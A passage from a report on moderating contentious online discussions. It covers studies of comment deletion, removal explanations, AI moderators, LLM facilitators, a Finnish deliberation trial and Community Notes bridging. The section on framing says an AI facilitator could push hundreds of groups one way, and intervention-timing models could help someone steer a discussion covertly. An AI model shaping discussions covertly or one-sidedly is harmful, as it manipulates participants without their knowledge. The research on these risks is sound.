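Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee deletion, because user reports and other systems also affect what gets deleted. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold prevented 0.06 violations per person and raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, each deletion would have prevented 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 violations.

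They applied this method to 412 million public comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. The table gives the results for threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, and for people with no recent violations:

| What happened next | Average just below the threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Comments in the thread that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.9 |
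| Posts and comments by the author within a week | 13 | −4.6 |
| Those that Facebook hid or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |

The author's violations fell by about half, partly because the author wrote less. As a share of what they wrote, violations fell by roughly a quarter. The drop in activity faded and was no longer statistically significant after three weeks, while the drop in violations was still present after four. This is better evidence of a lasting change than the CMV study could provide.

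Other people in the short threads also broke fewer rules, probably because they had no hostile comment to answer or copy, which fits the earlier experiment on how trolling spreads. They could not have learned from the punishment, since Facebook left no sign that it had deleted anything. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads, where any one comment matters less.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. The deletion estimates compare deletion with hiding, so they may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. They also apply only to borderline cases under a rule about violence. Commenters would find it much harder to recognise sarcasm or bad faith in a political argument as a violation, so they may learn less from a warning.

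### Explanations for the person sanctioned

Many people whose posts disappear don't know what they did wrong. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. At the time, neither Reddit nor most of its communities automatically notified people of removals. Users who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again.

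Explanations are also associated with better conduct. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) found that, in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, people who received an explanation had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that a more recent analysis by Shan and Qiu of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits links removal to fewer violations and more upvotes afterwards, especially when moderators gave a reason.

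Both analyses are observational. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the offender seems sincere, and communities that explain removals may be better run in other ways. The association could therefore be larger than the effect of explaining. Explanations may also have a downside, since Jhaver and his co-authors found that sanctioned users who received one went on to post less.

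The content of an explanation seems to matter. In an experiment for *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues asked 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal to judge the removal of someone else's post. Referring people to the general community guidelines made the outcome seem less fair and lowered trust. A participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok cites a "Community Guidelines violation" without naming the rule.

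*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, particularly when the original offence was harmful or illegal content. For formatting errors, which have a clear remedy, messages with step-by-step reasoning were associated with fewer repeat violations. The length itself may do no harm, because moderators may write more to people they expect to argue. Still, it makes sense to tell someone how to fix a title and to keep the message short when they have threatened another member.

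### Bystanders who read the explanation

A public explanation also reaches other members. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied r/AskReddit and r/science, where moderators posted 636 explanations in June 2022. They compared nearly 10,000 people who had commented in those threads with similar members who had not. Over the next six months, the bystanders posted more, and replies made up a larger share of what they wrote. Moderators removed the bystanders' posts as often as the comparison group's.

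The increase in posting may not be real. Bystanders had by definition commented in June, while comparison members needed only to have posted in the previous six months. Some comparison members may already have lost interest, which would make the bystanders look more active. The researchers also did not know who had read an explanation, since some people may have left the thread before it appeared.

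The unchanged removal rate is a more useful result for moderators. It suggests that people learn less from another member's removal than from their own, although Alsup reports that Shan and Qiu found some learning by observation. A bystander might also learn to avoid one offence but keep committing others. On a divisive subject, a public explanation can show both sides which rule the moderator applied. But it embarrasses the author in front of opponents, so a private message may be kinder when the offence was minor.

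### Warnings, bans and perceived fairness

Many forums, including CMV, increase the penalty with each offence. Facebook gave first-time offenders only a warning but suspended people with a recent violation for 24 hours. Such graduated sanctions give a person who made one mistake a chance to improve before facing a heavier penalty.

There is less evidence for graduated sanctions than their popularity suggests. Among repeat offenders on Facebook, deletion and suspension together prevented about 0.28 violations over four weeks, compared with 0.19 for deletion and a warning among first-time offenders. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effects as similar in size, and the margins of error overlap. The two groups also have different histories, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of suspension. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study which found that people temporarily blocked by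 Wikipedia administrators were more likely to break rules afterwards, but the study did not claim that the block was the cause. To test whether graduated sanctions work, a forum would have to give similar offenders different penalties at random.

People who consider a penalty fair may be more willing to follow the rules, but the evidence is mixed. The course notes *Psychology of Content Moderation* summarise Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler's 2025 study of Nextdoor, where neighbours use their real names. They surveyed 1,004 people who had had content removed and 2,536 who had reported content, then followed their activity for three months. Those who thought moderation was fair visited more often and reported more content, but they did not have less of their own content removed, contrary to earlier findings on Twitter and Facebook. About a third of those surveyed about a removal could not remember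 it, so their opinion of its fairness is a poor guide to its effect.

What people consider fair also depends on the offence. In *Content moderation justice and fairness on social media* (2024), an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter, participants thought measures meant to repair harm were fairer for offences that were legal than for illegal ones. Most offences in a contentious discussion are legal, so this supports starting with a conversation or a request to edit. However, the study was small and used imagined cases.

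### Reactions to AI moderators

An AI moderator can explain every removal, which volunteers rarely have time to do. Whether people accept its decisions depends partly on whom they compare it with. People in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues rated an algorithmic moderator as more transparent than a human one, especially when neither gave a reason. But *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) found that participants in a two-day simulation of a social media site saw less accountability, and trusted the decision less, when an AI system had moderated a comment than when other users had.

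The simulation resembles a volunteer-run forum more closely, because its human moderators were fellow users. Gonçalves and colleagues tested moderation by a platform, which people may already regard as remote. Both experiments measured the opinions of onlookers, who might react differently if a machine removed their own comments.

Zhou and colleagues examined what people did after a removal. They counted someone as compliant if the person neither cut back sharply on posting nor kept breaking rules. The average estimated probability of compliance was 4.5 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a moderation team's shared account. People were also less likely to cut back sharply on posting after a bot's message. The researchers suggest that a bot's decision feels less like a personal judgement.

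But bots and humans handle different offences. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned the account, often because it was too new or its score was too low, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. Someone whose account is too new can comply by waiting. The gap persisted within each type of violation and was wider for serious ones, but bots probably still handled the more obvious cases. The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in their usernames. Most of these bots probably applied simple filters, so the result may not apply to an LLM that accuses someone of arguing in bad faith.

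### Conversations after a removal

An LLM can also discuss the offence with the person who committed it, which is exhausting work for volunteer moderators. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven large subreddits between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people who had recently had toxic comments removed, and 893 took part. A control group had no conversation. The others talked with a chatbot that used one of five approaches, such as telling a story, appealing to the community's norms or encouraging reflection.

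About 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and 38% did with one approach. Another 21% of conversations contained some hostility. Over the following month, none of the approaches significantly reduced toxic behaviour compared with the control group.

This is the most direct evidence on whether an AI system can reform offenders, and it is discouraging. Only 12% of those invited responded, and the people who had been most hostile before were the least likely to have a positive conversation, so the chatbots may have helped mainly those who needed it least. Today's models could be more persuasive, but that might not help someone who already agrees that they behaved badly and loses their temper again a week later.

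Simulation results are more hopeful. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), personalised messages reduced toxicity more than the other strategies tested. However, the simulated users were LLM agents, and Foote and colleagues' results show how much real people's behaviour can differ from what they say in a conversation.

### How wrongful removals add up

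If removal changes behaviour, a wrongful removal can change it for the worse. Suppose an AI moderator mistakes Joel's customer count for an attack on cyclists and tells him within seconds that he has broken the civility rule. He may stop posting evidence, or conclude that the forum doesn't allow opposition to closing Mill Street. A fluent explanation makes this worse because it names a specific rule that he never broke. A human moderator can make the same mistake, but an AI moderator can repeat it in hundreds of threads before anyone notices.

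Graduated sanctions increase the harm done by wrongful removals. If a forum bans people after three removals in six months, and its AI moderator wrongly removes 5% of acceptable comments, a member who writes 40 acceptable comments in that time will have two removed on average. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the member has about a 32% chance of at least three removals, and therefore of a ban.

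Members whose dialect the model misclassifies more often are more likely to be banned. At the error rates in the earlier example, 14% for speakers of one dialect and 4% for everyone else, the chance of a ban would be about 93% for the first group and 21% for the second. At an error rate of 0.3%, it would be about one in 4,000. Real errors cluster by topic and style, so someone who keeps writing about the same subject could face a higher chance of a ban than these figures suggest.

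To prevent this, a forum can let the AI moderator take down a comment at once but count the removal towards a ban only after a human has confirmed it. The explanation can quote the words at issue and offer a simple way to appeal, so that the author can revise the comment or contest a mistaken removal.

### Measuring the effect of instant removal

An AI moderator that acts within seconds also removes the delay that the CMV study relied on. Nobody has time to post between the offence and the removal, so there are no people like Ana for comparison. The Facebook method still works where a system gives each comment a score and acts above a fixed threshold. But an LLM that reads the rules and returns a verdict may not produce a usable score, and even with a good score, the method shows only what happens to borderline comments.

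Otherwise, a forum has to randomise, which it can do without leaving threats up. It can remove every violation and randomly choose whether the author receives a short or detailed reason, or whether a minor first offence leads to a warning or a request to edit. For doubtful comments, it can randomly choose between removing them at once and waiting for a human to review them.

Researchers can try riskier variations on a simulated site first. *VIRENA* (2026) describes a research platform where an AI moderator can flag messages, delete them or show a warning. Researchers can randomise how long the moderator waits to react and set how many violations lead to a ban. But a participant banned from a simulation loses much less than someone banned from a community they have belonged to for years.

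In a live experiment, human raters should judge each commenter's later comments without knowing which message that person received. If the AI moderator does the judging, a commenter who has only learned to avoid its filter will look reformed. The analysis also has to include everyone who was sanctioned, even those who never post again. Otherwise, a message that drives difficult members away will appear to improve their behaviour.

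## Facilitating a discussion while it runs

Facilitation starts earlier than removals and bans, which come after someone has broken a rule. It mostly involves people who haven't broken any, so a facilitator has no violation to point to and has to rely on questions, invitations and good timing.

### What a facilitator does turn by turn

*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) draws on three catalogues of facilitators' tactics, one each from online consultations on proposed regulations, conversations in which people share personal stories, and radio and television debates. Most of the tactics would also be useful in the Mill Street thread.

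A facilitator could open by asking, "How would closing Mill Street to cars change your week?" Supporters and opponents can both answer that, whereas "How can we make Mill Street safer?" assumes the street is dangerous. If a participant writes that half his customers drive, the facilitator could ask how he counted them. If a woman who uses a wheelchair has posted once and received no reply, the facilitator could ask what the closure would mean for her. If three people start complaining about bin collections, the facilitator could suggest a separate thread and repeat the last unanswered question about the street.

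If Mara and Joel start insulting each other, the facilitator can restate the question they disagree on, whether customers who now drive would come on foot, and ask each what evidence would settle it. But if Mara is the first to ask Joel how he counted, the facilitator should stay silent.

Facilitators disagree about how far to get involved in the substance of a discussion. Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy tells moderators not to express opinions, add outside information or even correct false statements, so a false claim stands until another participant challenges it. Facilitators in the consultations on regulations point people to relevant information and ask for sources, but a person they correct may start to see them as opponents. Stanford's moderators can hold back because participants receive balanced briefing materials beforehand, unlike members of an ordinary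 forum.

### Facilitation among people who agree

Facilitation can also matter when participants already agree. Like-minded people often become more extreme after talking to each other, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) compared like-minded groups that talked freely with ones that had a facilitator and discussion rules. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the facilitated ones.

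The groups met in person, where walking out is awkward and everyone can see who has not spoken. The facilitated groups had rules as well as a facilitator, so we cannot tell which made the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that a forum where nearly everyone agrees may need a facilitator as much as one where people fight.

### Forecasting a quarrel

A facilitator who wants to cool a quarrel has to notice it early. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, tested whether software could do this. They collected discussions between Wikipedia editors that began politely, and paired each one that later produced a personal attack with one that stayed civil. Their program read only the first comment and reply. Discussions that stayed civil had more thanks, greetings and hedges such as "I think", while those that turned into attacks had more blunt questions and sentences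 beginning with "you". The program picked the discussion that would go wrong in about 62% of pairs, compared with 72% for human readers and 50% for guessing.

A facilitator needs a forecast that changes as the discussion develops. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) built a model that produces one. The model first learned from many ordinary conversations how one comment tends to follow another. They then trained it on conversations whose endings they knew. After each new comment, the model uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability of an attack, and it raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold.

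On ChangeMyView, a conversation counted as going wrong if moderators removed a comment for rudeness. The model flagged about 78% of the conversations that went wrong and about 51% of those that did not. Half of the test conversations went wrong, far more than in a normal forum. If only 50 of 1,000 did, the same error rates would produce about 39 correct alarms and 480 false ones. Language models have improved a lot since 2019, so a current one would probably do better. But whether a quarrel breaks out also depends on things that are not in the text, such as who opens the thread next.

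A false alarm does less harm here than in automatic removal because nobody loses a comment. If the alarm only alerts a moderator, it wastes a minute of reading. A public message such as "let's keep this civil" does more harm. Suppose Mara and Joel are arguing sharply about his customer count and both are enjoying it. The message implies to them and everyone reading that they have done something wrong, and it may end the thread's first serious exchange of evidence. A forum could therefore alert moderators at a fairly low probability and post in public only at a much higher one. It could also warn writers privately while they compose replies, as *Thread With Caution* did with ChangeMyView members.

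Forecasts are also hard to evaluate once a forum acts on them. If a facilitator steps in and the discussion stays calm, the alarm looks false even if the facilitator prevented a fight. To find out whether stepping in prevents fights, a forum would have to act on a random half of the alarms and compare how the two sets of conversations ended.

### When people and models choose to step in

Predicting attacks covers only a small part of a facilitator's work, since a thread can stay polite while half its members say nothing. Tsirmpas and colleagues asked more broadly when a facilitator should intervene. They combined nine collections of discussions, including Wikipedia disputes, Reddit threads, public consultations and formal debates, and drew 1,224 excerpts of six comments each. Removing the excerpts that participants flagged as too garbled to judge left 721.

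The researchers recruited 11 people with experience in labelling text and trained them in facilitation tactics; ten finished. For each excerpt, participants rated whether they would encourage something in the discussion, discourage something, or stay out. Six open-weight LLMs did the same task: OLMo 2 (7B and 32B), Qwen 2.5 (7B and 32B), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Most of the people stayed out of a large majority of the discussions. The share of excerpts in which they wanted to encourage something was about 20–30% for some and 35–40% for others. The LLMs wanted to intervene much more often, usually to encourage. The contrast is sharpest in 36 excerpts where no human agreed with the majority of the models:

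| Judgement | Humans | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage something | 5.4% | 52.3% |
| Discourage something | 29.6% | 22.7% |
| Both | 3.7% | 19.4% |
| Stay out | 61.3% | 5.6% |

These percentages exaggerate the usual gap because the researchers picked the excerpts for their disagreement, but they show the kind of mistake the models make. Many of the excerpts contained little more than greetings, thanks or a long story, and the models treated them as opportunities for praise. They also overlooked some hostility. In an argument about gender roles and childcare, one person aimed a crude description of pregnancy at another. All ten humans and both Llama models chose to discourage this, while Qwen 2.5 32B and both OLMo models chose encouragement, perhaps because the two people were exchanging arguments.

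The comparison was not quite equal, because the human participants' written guidelines included a warning that too many interventions can annoy people, and the models' main prompt did not. The researchers also tried five other prompts on a fifth of the sample, including two with warnings against intervening too much. The models' answers stayed broadly similar, so the missing warning probably explains only part of the gap. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the human participants were trained labellers rather than working facilitators. The result is mainly a reason to test a model's timing before using it.

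In a second task, models read a comment and up to three preceding comments, then predicted whether the real facilitator had spoken next. Among the LLMs, OLMo 2 7B predicted an intervention almost every time. Qwen 2.5 32B identified only 2–6% of the actual interventions in four of the five collections, though it did better on Wikipedia disputes.

The researchers also trained classifiers based on ModernBERT, a much smaller language model, on earlier discussions, and these were more consistent. They caught between 49% and 72% of interventions, depending on the collection, and 32–42% of the interventions they predicted had happened. The researchers consider such classifiers more reliable than off-the-shelf LLMs, but the advantage is modest. OLMo 2 7B was right in 25–36% of cases by predicting an intervention nearly every time. Raising the classifiers' threshold helped little, because they then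 missed more interventions and their remaining predictions were not much more accurate.

Both tasks assume that human facilitators choose the right moments to intervene. This is a reasonable starting point, but neither task measures whether a discussion went better after a facilitator intervened.

### A platform without a moderator

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform avoids much of the timing problem by replacing a facilitator's judgement with fixed procedures. Its builders describe it in Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Between 2018 and 2025, more than 30,000 people used it to discuss public questions by video in groups of about 8 to 15. No human or artificial character chairs the conversation, because the builders wanted participants to talk to each other and manage the discussion themselves.

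Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button. If nobody else is talking, their microphone opens for 45 seconds. Otherwise they join a queue that everyone can see. A participant with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. In early tests, people preferred this simple queue to a less transparent one that distributed speaking time slightly more equally.

The platform also sends private prompts, or nudges, to people who are quiet. Everyone receives one when no one has spoken for 20 seconds, and an individual typically receives one after three minutes without speaking. Some nudges include the person's name, and others include a question about the argument the group has discussed least. A human moderator prompting someone in a room has to single them out in front of the others. The platform skips some nudges at random, which lets its builders measure whether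 the rest work.

The group controls the agenda within limits. Any participant can call a private vote on moving to the next item, which passes if at least two people and more than half of those who respond vote in favour. The software reminds the group when 90% and 100% of the allotted time has passed, and moves on automatically at 120%. The last item ends on time regardless of what the group wants.

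The platform has no moderator in the room, and its AI only transcribes speech, tracks which arguments have come up and flags language that may be abusive. The software then polls the other participants about the flagged remark and passes the result to human supervisors, who can mute or remove the speaker.

Timed turns prevent anyone from dominating, but they delay replies. In a group of 12 where everyone wants to speak, the last person in the queue waits just over eight minutes. By then, the claim they wanted to answer may be ten speakers old. This matters more in contentious discussion, where a direct reply to an opponent is often the most valuable contribution. A written forum does not need a queue because people can post at the same time. It could still use the private nudges, the votes on moving on and the list of arguments nobody has discussed.

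### The Finnish trial

In November 2023, researchers in Finland compared the platform directly with human moderators. They invited a random sample of 30,000 people, and 671 took part for one weekend each. The topics were supervised rooms for drug users, legalising cannabis, and two proposals to cut fuel taxes. Chance assigned each participant to one of three settings, described in Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, the project's report in Finnish:

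| Setting | Participants | Very or fairly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| In person, human moderator | 200 | 95% |
| Video call, human moderator | 234 | 93% |
| Stanford platform, no human moderator | 237 | 83% |

The human moderators had four training sessions and strict instructions to step in only when the conversation stalled or when a participant dominated it, said nothing, or was disrespectful.

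Across all participants, support for legalising cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and support for abolishing a tax on diesel cars fell from 6.1 to 4.9. Participants' average share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 30% to 56%. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised in all three settings, and that the amount of change differed only slightly.

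This is good evidence that removing the human moderator did not spoil the event, and Herne points out in Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that the automated version is considerably cheaper. The evidence that the platform facilitates as well as a person is weaker, because all three settings had the same briefing pack and expert hearings, which may have produced most of the change in opinion. No group received these and then talked without any moderation, so the trial cannot show how much either kind of moderation contributed.

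About 17% of people on the platform were less than fairly satisfied, compared with 7% on video calls. The missing moderator may explain this difference, but the queue, the time limits or technical trouble may also explain it, because the two online groups used different software. Gelauff and colleagues report that a later audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed the Finnish findings under harder technical conditions.

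Similar average shifts can also hide different changes among individuals. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose measuring whether a discussion changes who agrees with whom. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose four residents hold different views on closing Mill Street, from strongly against to strongly in favour. If a discussion makes everyone two points more favourable, the average moves but the camps stay the same. All six pairs of residents keep their order, so the rank correlation τ is 1. If the two residents in the middle swap places, one pair reverses and τ falls to (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. In two online polls with 6,342 and 1,529 participants, deliberation changed the order of participants' opinions more than the passage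 of time did in control groups. Such reordering may matter more to a divided town than a change in the average, because people who change places have to find new allies. However, the polls tested the whole event, not the facilitation alone.

People in these trials accepted an invitation to a scheduled event. In Finland they also used their real names, appeared on camera and received €200. Forum members can be anonymous, arrive angry and leave at any time. An experiment by Berk, Tomás-Valiente and Hangartner comes closer to those conditions. It randomises whether clearly identified moderators take part in comment sections of the Swiss online newspaper 20Minuten.

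### Helping people listen

Some facilitators aim to improve listening rather than speaking. Shota Gelovani presented an experiment on this at a conference in September 2024, and the media researcher Axel Bruns summarised it in a blog post, *Impacts of Human and AI Moderation on Democratic Listening Online* (2024). In the project, good listening meant understanding other people's views, spotting errors in those views, responding to their substance and making the people feel heard.

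The researchers built several versions of an online forum. One had buttons designed to encourage listening, another had a human moderator who promoted it, and another had an AI moderator with the same task. They then held 40 half-hour discussions about climate change. Both moderators increased listening somewhat, the AI very slightly more than the human. Groups of more than 15 quickly became less efficient, which is consistent with the preferred group size on the Stanford platform.

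The result is encouraging, but it comes from a short summary of a talk, which gives no effect sizes. The 40 discussions were divided among several versions, so each version probably had little more than a dozen, and the AI's small lead could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that an AI facilitator with a narrow, well-defined task did not do noticeably worse than a person. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people listen better once the half-hour is over.

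Getting hostile people to behave better is harder. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho and Liu, 2025) found that suitably prompted LLMs gave specific and fair feedback on toxic behaviour but struggled to make users more respectful or cooperative. Similarly, in the chatbot conversations with sanctioned Reddit users, many reflected on their conduct but behaved no better afterwards.

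### Stepping in too often

An AI facilitator can write a sensible message after every comment with almost no effort, and only a limit set by its designers will stop it from doing so. Human facilitators wrote about a third of the comments in most of the collections that Tsirmpas and colleagues examined, but many of those collections came from live conversations, where saying "Thank you, Peter" takes a second and helps people take turns. In a written thread, the same message takes up space, may notify everyone and pushes the comment it praises further from any substantive reply.

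A facilitator can also intervene too little. If it waits for certainty, it will miss the wheelchair user who posted once and is about to give up. Private nudges suit quiet members because an unnecessary one bothers only one person. Public messages need a stricter limit, such as one for every 20 comments unless a human approves more. Praise is the easiest to cut, since the LLMs overused it most and a thread loses little without it.

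### Power over the framing

Facilitators influence what the argument is about by choosing the opening question, deciding which remarks are off-topic and selecting the claims that need evidence. If an AI facilitator asks one participant for data but doesn't question another's claims about safety, it has taken a side, even if it never states an opinion.

Human facilitators can also sway a discussion. Alice Siu, who works with the Stanford platform, said at an event reported by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that some moderators add too many of their own views even after a lot of training, which can deter participants from giving theirs. But different moderators have different biases, which may partly cancel out in a large event, whereas a single AI system could push hundreds of groups in the same direction.

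This power grows as an AI facilitator contributes more to the substance of a discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that follows a chat and introduces arguments that nobody has made. In two randomised experiments, the bot significantly widened the range of arguments, and telling participants that it was an AI made no significant difference. A system described in *Beyond Moderation* goes further. Between rounds of discussion, it drafts statements that participants may agree on and then proposes what they should discuss next.

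In a like-minded group, raising a missing argument may be the only way members hear the other side's case. But an argument may also be missing because everyone present considers it weak or irrelevant, and raising it then gives it more attention than it deserves. Somebody has to decide which arguments belong on the list. The Stanford platform's nudges draw only on arguments the organisers have vetted in advance. This lets others inspect the choice, but it leaves out good points the organisers never thought of.

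A forum could ask members from each side to approve the opening question and the list of arguments. It could also publish a log of the facilitator's messages, so that anyone can count how often the facilitator asked each side for evidence. At a minimum, the forum should tell participants about the system. Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend both this and human oversight, warning that models that predict when to intervene could also help someone steer a discussion covertly. Disclosure did not make the bot that added arguments less effective, so a forum has little to lose by it.

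### Depending on the facilitator

If members expect a facilitator to ask for reasons, they may stop asking each other. In the Mill Street thread, Mara's question about the customer count brought out information and showed Joel that an opponent took his evidence seriously. If software asks the question first, Joel gets the same chance to explain, but he doesn't learn whether Mara takes his evidence seriously.

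The worry that participants will come to depend on a facilitator is partly why the Stanford platform has no moderator figure, although the Finnish trial did not test whether its users became better at running a discussion on their own. Dependence may be acceptable in some places, such as a forum where strangers argue once and never meet again. Such a forum gains little from teaching people to manage without help, unlike a small town, whose residents will have to argue with each other for years.

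A forum could test whether members have come to depend on the facilitator by switching it off in randomly chosen threads after several months, then counting how often members ask each other for reasons and draw in people who have gone quiet. If they do this less than members of similar forums that never had a facilitator, the facilitator has weakened their habit of doing it themselves. A simple precaution is to have the facilitator wait, perhaps an hour, before asking a question, so that members have time to ask it first.

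## How votes, ranking and AI summaries find agreement

Members who read only the top of a long thread, or a summary of it, tend to assume that it shows what the group thinks. The town seems worried about its shops if Joel's customer count comes first under the Mill Street post, and about safety if the first comment is about a child hit by a van. Whoever orders or summarises a discussion therefore shapes what members believe their neighbours think, even without removing anything.

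### Early votes and total approval

Reddit ranks posts and comments largely by members' votes. Each vote influences later ones, because readers can often see the score and are less likely to see a comment that ranks low. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes two experiments, on 93,019 Reddit posts and 128,316 comments, in which researchers cast upvotes or downvotes at random. A random downvote lowered the average final score of both posts and comments, and a random upvote raised the average for posts. A forum can weaken the effect by hiding scores and shuffling the order of comments for the first few hours.

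Ranking comments by total approval would favour the larger side even if everyone voted independently. If 80 of 100 voters want Mill Street closed and most people upvote what they agree with, supporters' comments will fill the top of the thread. An opponent's comment that a dozen supporters upvoted will rank below a pro-closure slogan with votes only from supporters.

### How bridging works

Bridging deals with this problem by looking at who approves as well as how many. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then models each rating as follows:

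predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how lenient each rater is. The two factors place raters and notes on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and publication depends mainly on it.

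According to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the algorithm finds the rater factors that best fit all the past ratings, and these factors closely track political leaning. Raters' political leanings are not an input to the algorithm.

Suppose someone posts that closing Mill Street would bankrupt every shop on it, and 100 people rate two notes on the post. Eighty support the closure (rater factor +1) and 20 oppose it (−1). Note A calls the post propaganda from the car lobby, which all the supporters rate helpful and all the opponents rate not helpful. Note B links to a survey of the shops. On each side, half the raters find it helpful and half somewhat helpful. Take the overall mean as 0.2, and assume that all raters are equally lenient:

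| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from supporters | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from opponents | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from all 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents. For note B, it gives 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75 for everyone. Note A has the higher average rating, but X requires a note intercept of at least 0.40, so only note B can appear. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm, explains that a note with an intercept of −0.08 or less counts as not helpful, and that notes between the two thresholds need more ratings. X also applies further checks, including a limit on the note factor.

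The example leaves out a penalty that pulls the intercept towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero. With 20 ratings, note B would score 0.55 × 20 ÷ (20 + 8.97), or 0.38, and would have to wait until it had 24 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty helps prevent a note from being published because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

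*Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's algorithm also uses only one scale of viewpoints, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. But a town may divide in more than one way. If the scale captures left and right, a note that pleases shopkeepers of both parties and annoys everyone else could appear to bridge a divide.

### What bridging changed on X

Until 28 February 2022, X used majority rule to decide which notes to display. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. People seem to have criticised each other more often, but their criticism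 followed the divide between the camps less closely.

The change in rules may not be the cause, because Community Notes was also growing at the time. However, the pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods. Independent evaluators rated a sample of the later notes as more helpful on average, but with 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new algorithm because it requires broader agreement.

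*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that reposts fell by 46.1% after X attached a note to a post. The reduction over a post's whole life was only 11.6%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. The University of Rochester reports that users were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only contributors could see the note.

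The main weaknesses are delay and coverage. Bertani and colleagues found that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, but half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta publishes about 6% under a similar system. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that only 10% of a sample of widely seen false claims received a visible note during two American hurricanes in 2024. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the programme significantly reduced overall engagement with misleading posts.

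Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed X's other main checks but not the intercept threshold. About a third would have passed it with enough additional ratings like those they already had. He proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as good as the notes that only X's system published.

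A forum could use the same method to rank comments. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) proposes it for replies that counter misinformation, and points out that it needs only users' votes. Delay would matter less in a town debate that lasts for weeks, but a small forum may never have enough votes. Note B needed 24 ratings from people whose earlier ratings had revealed their viewpoint, but many forum comments receive two or three.

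### Notes written by AI systems

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this arrangement, in which people and LLMs both write notes but only people rate them.

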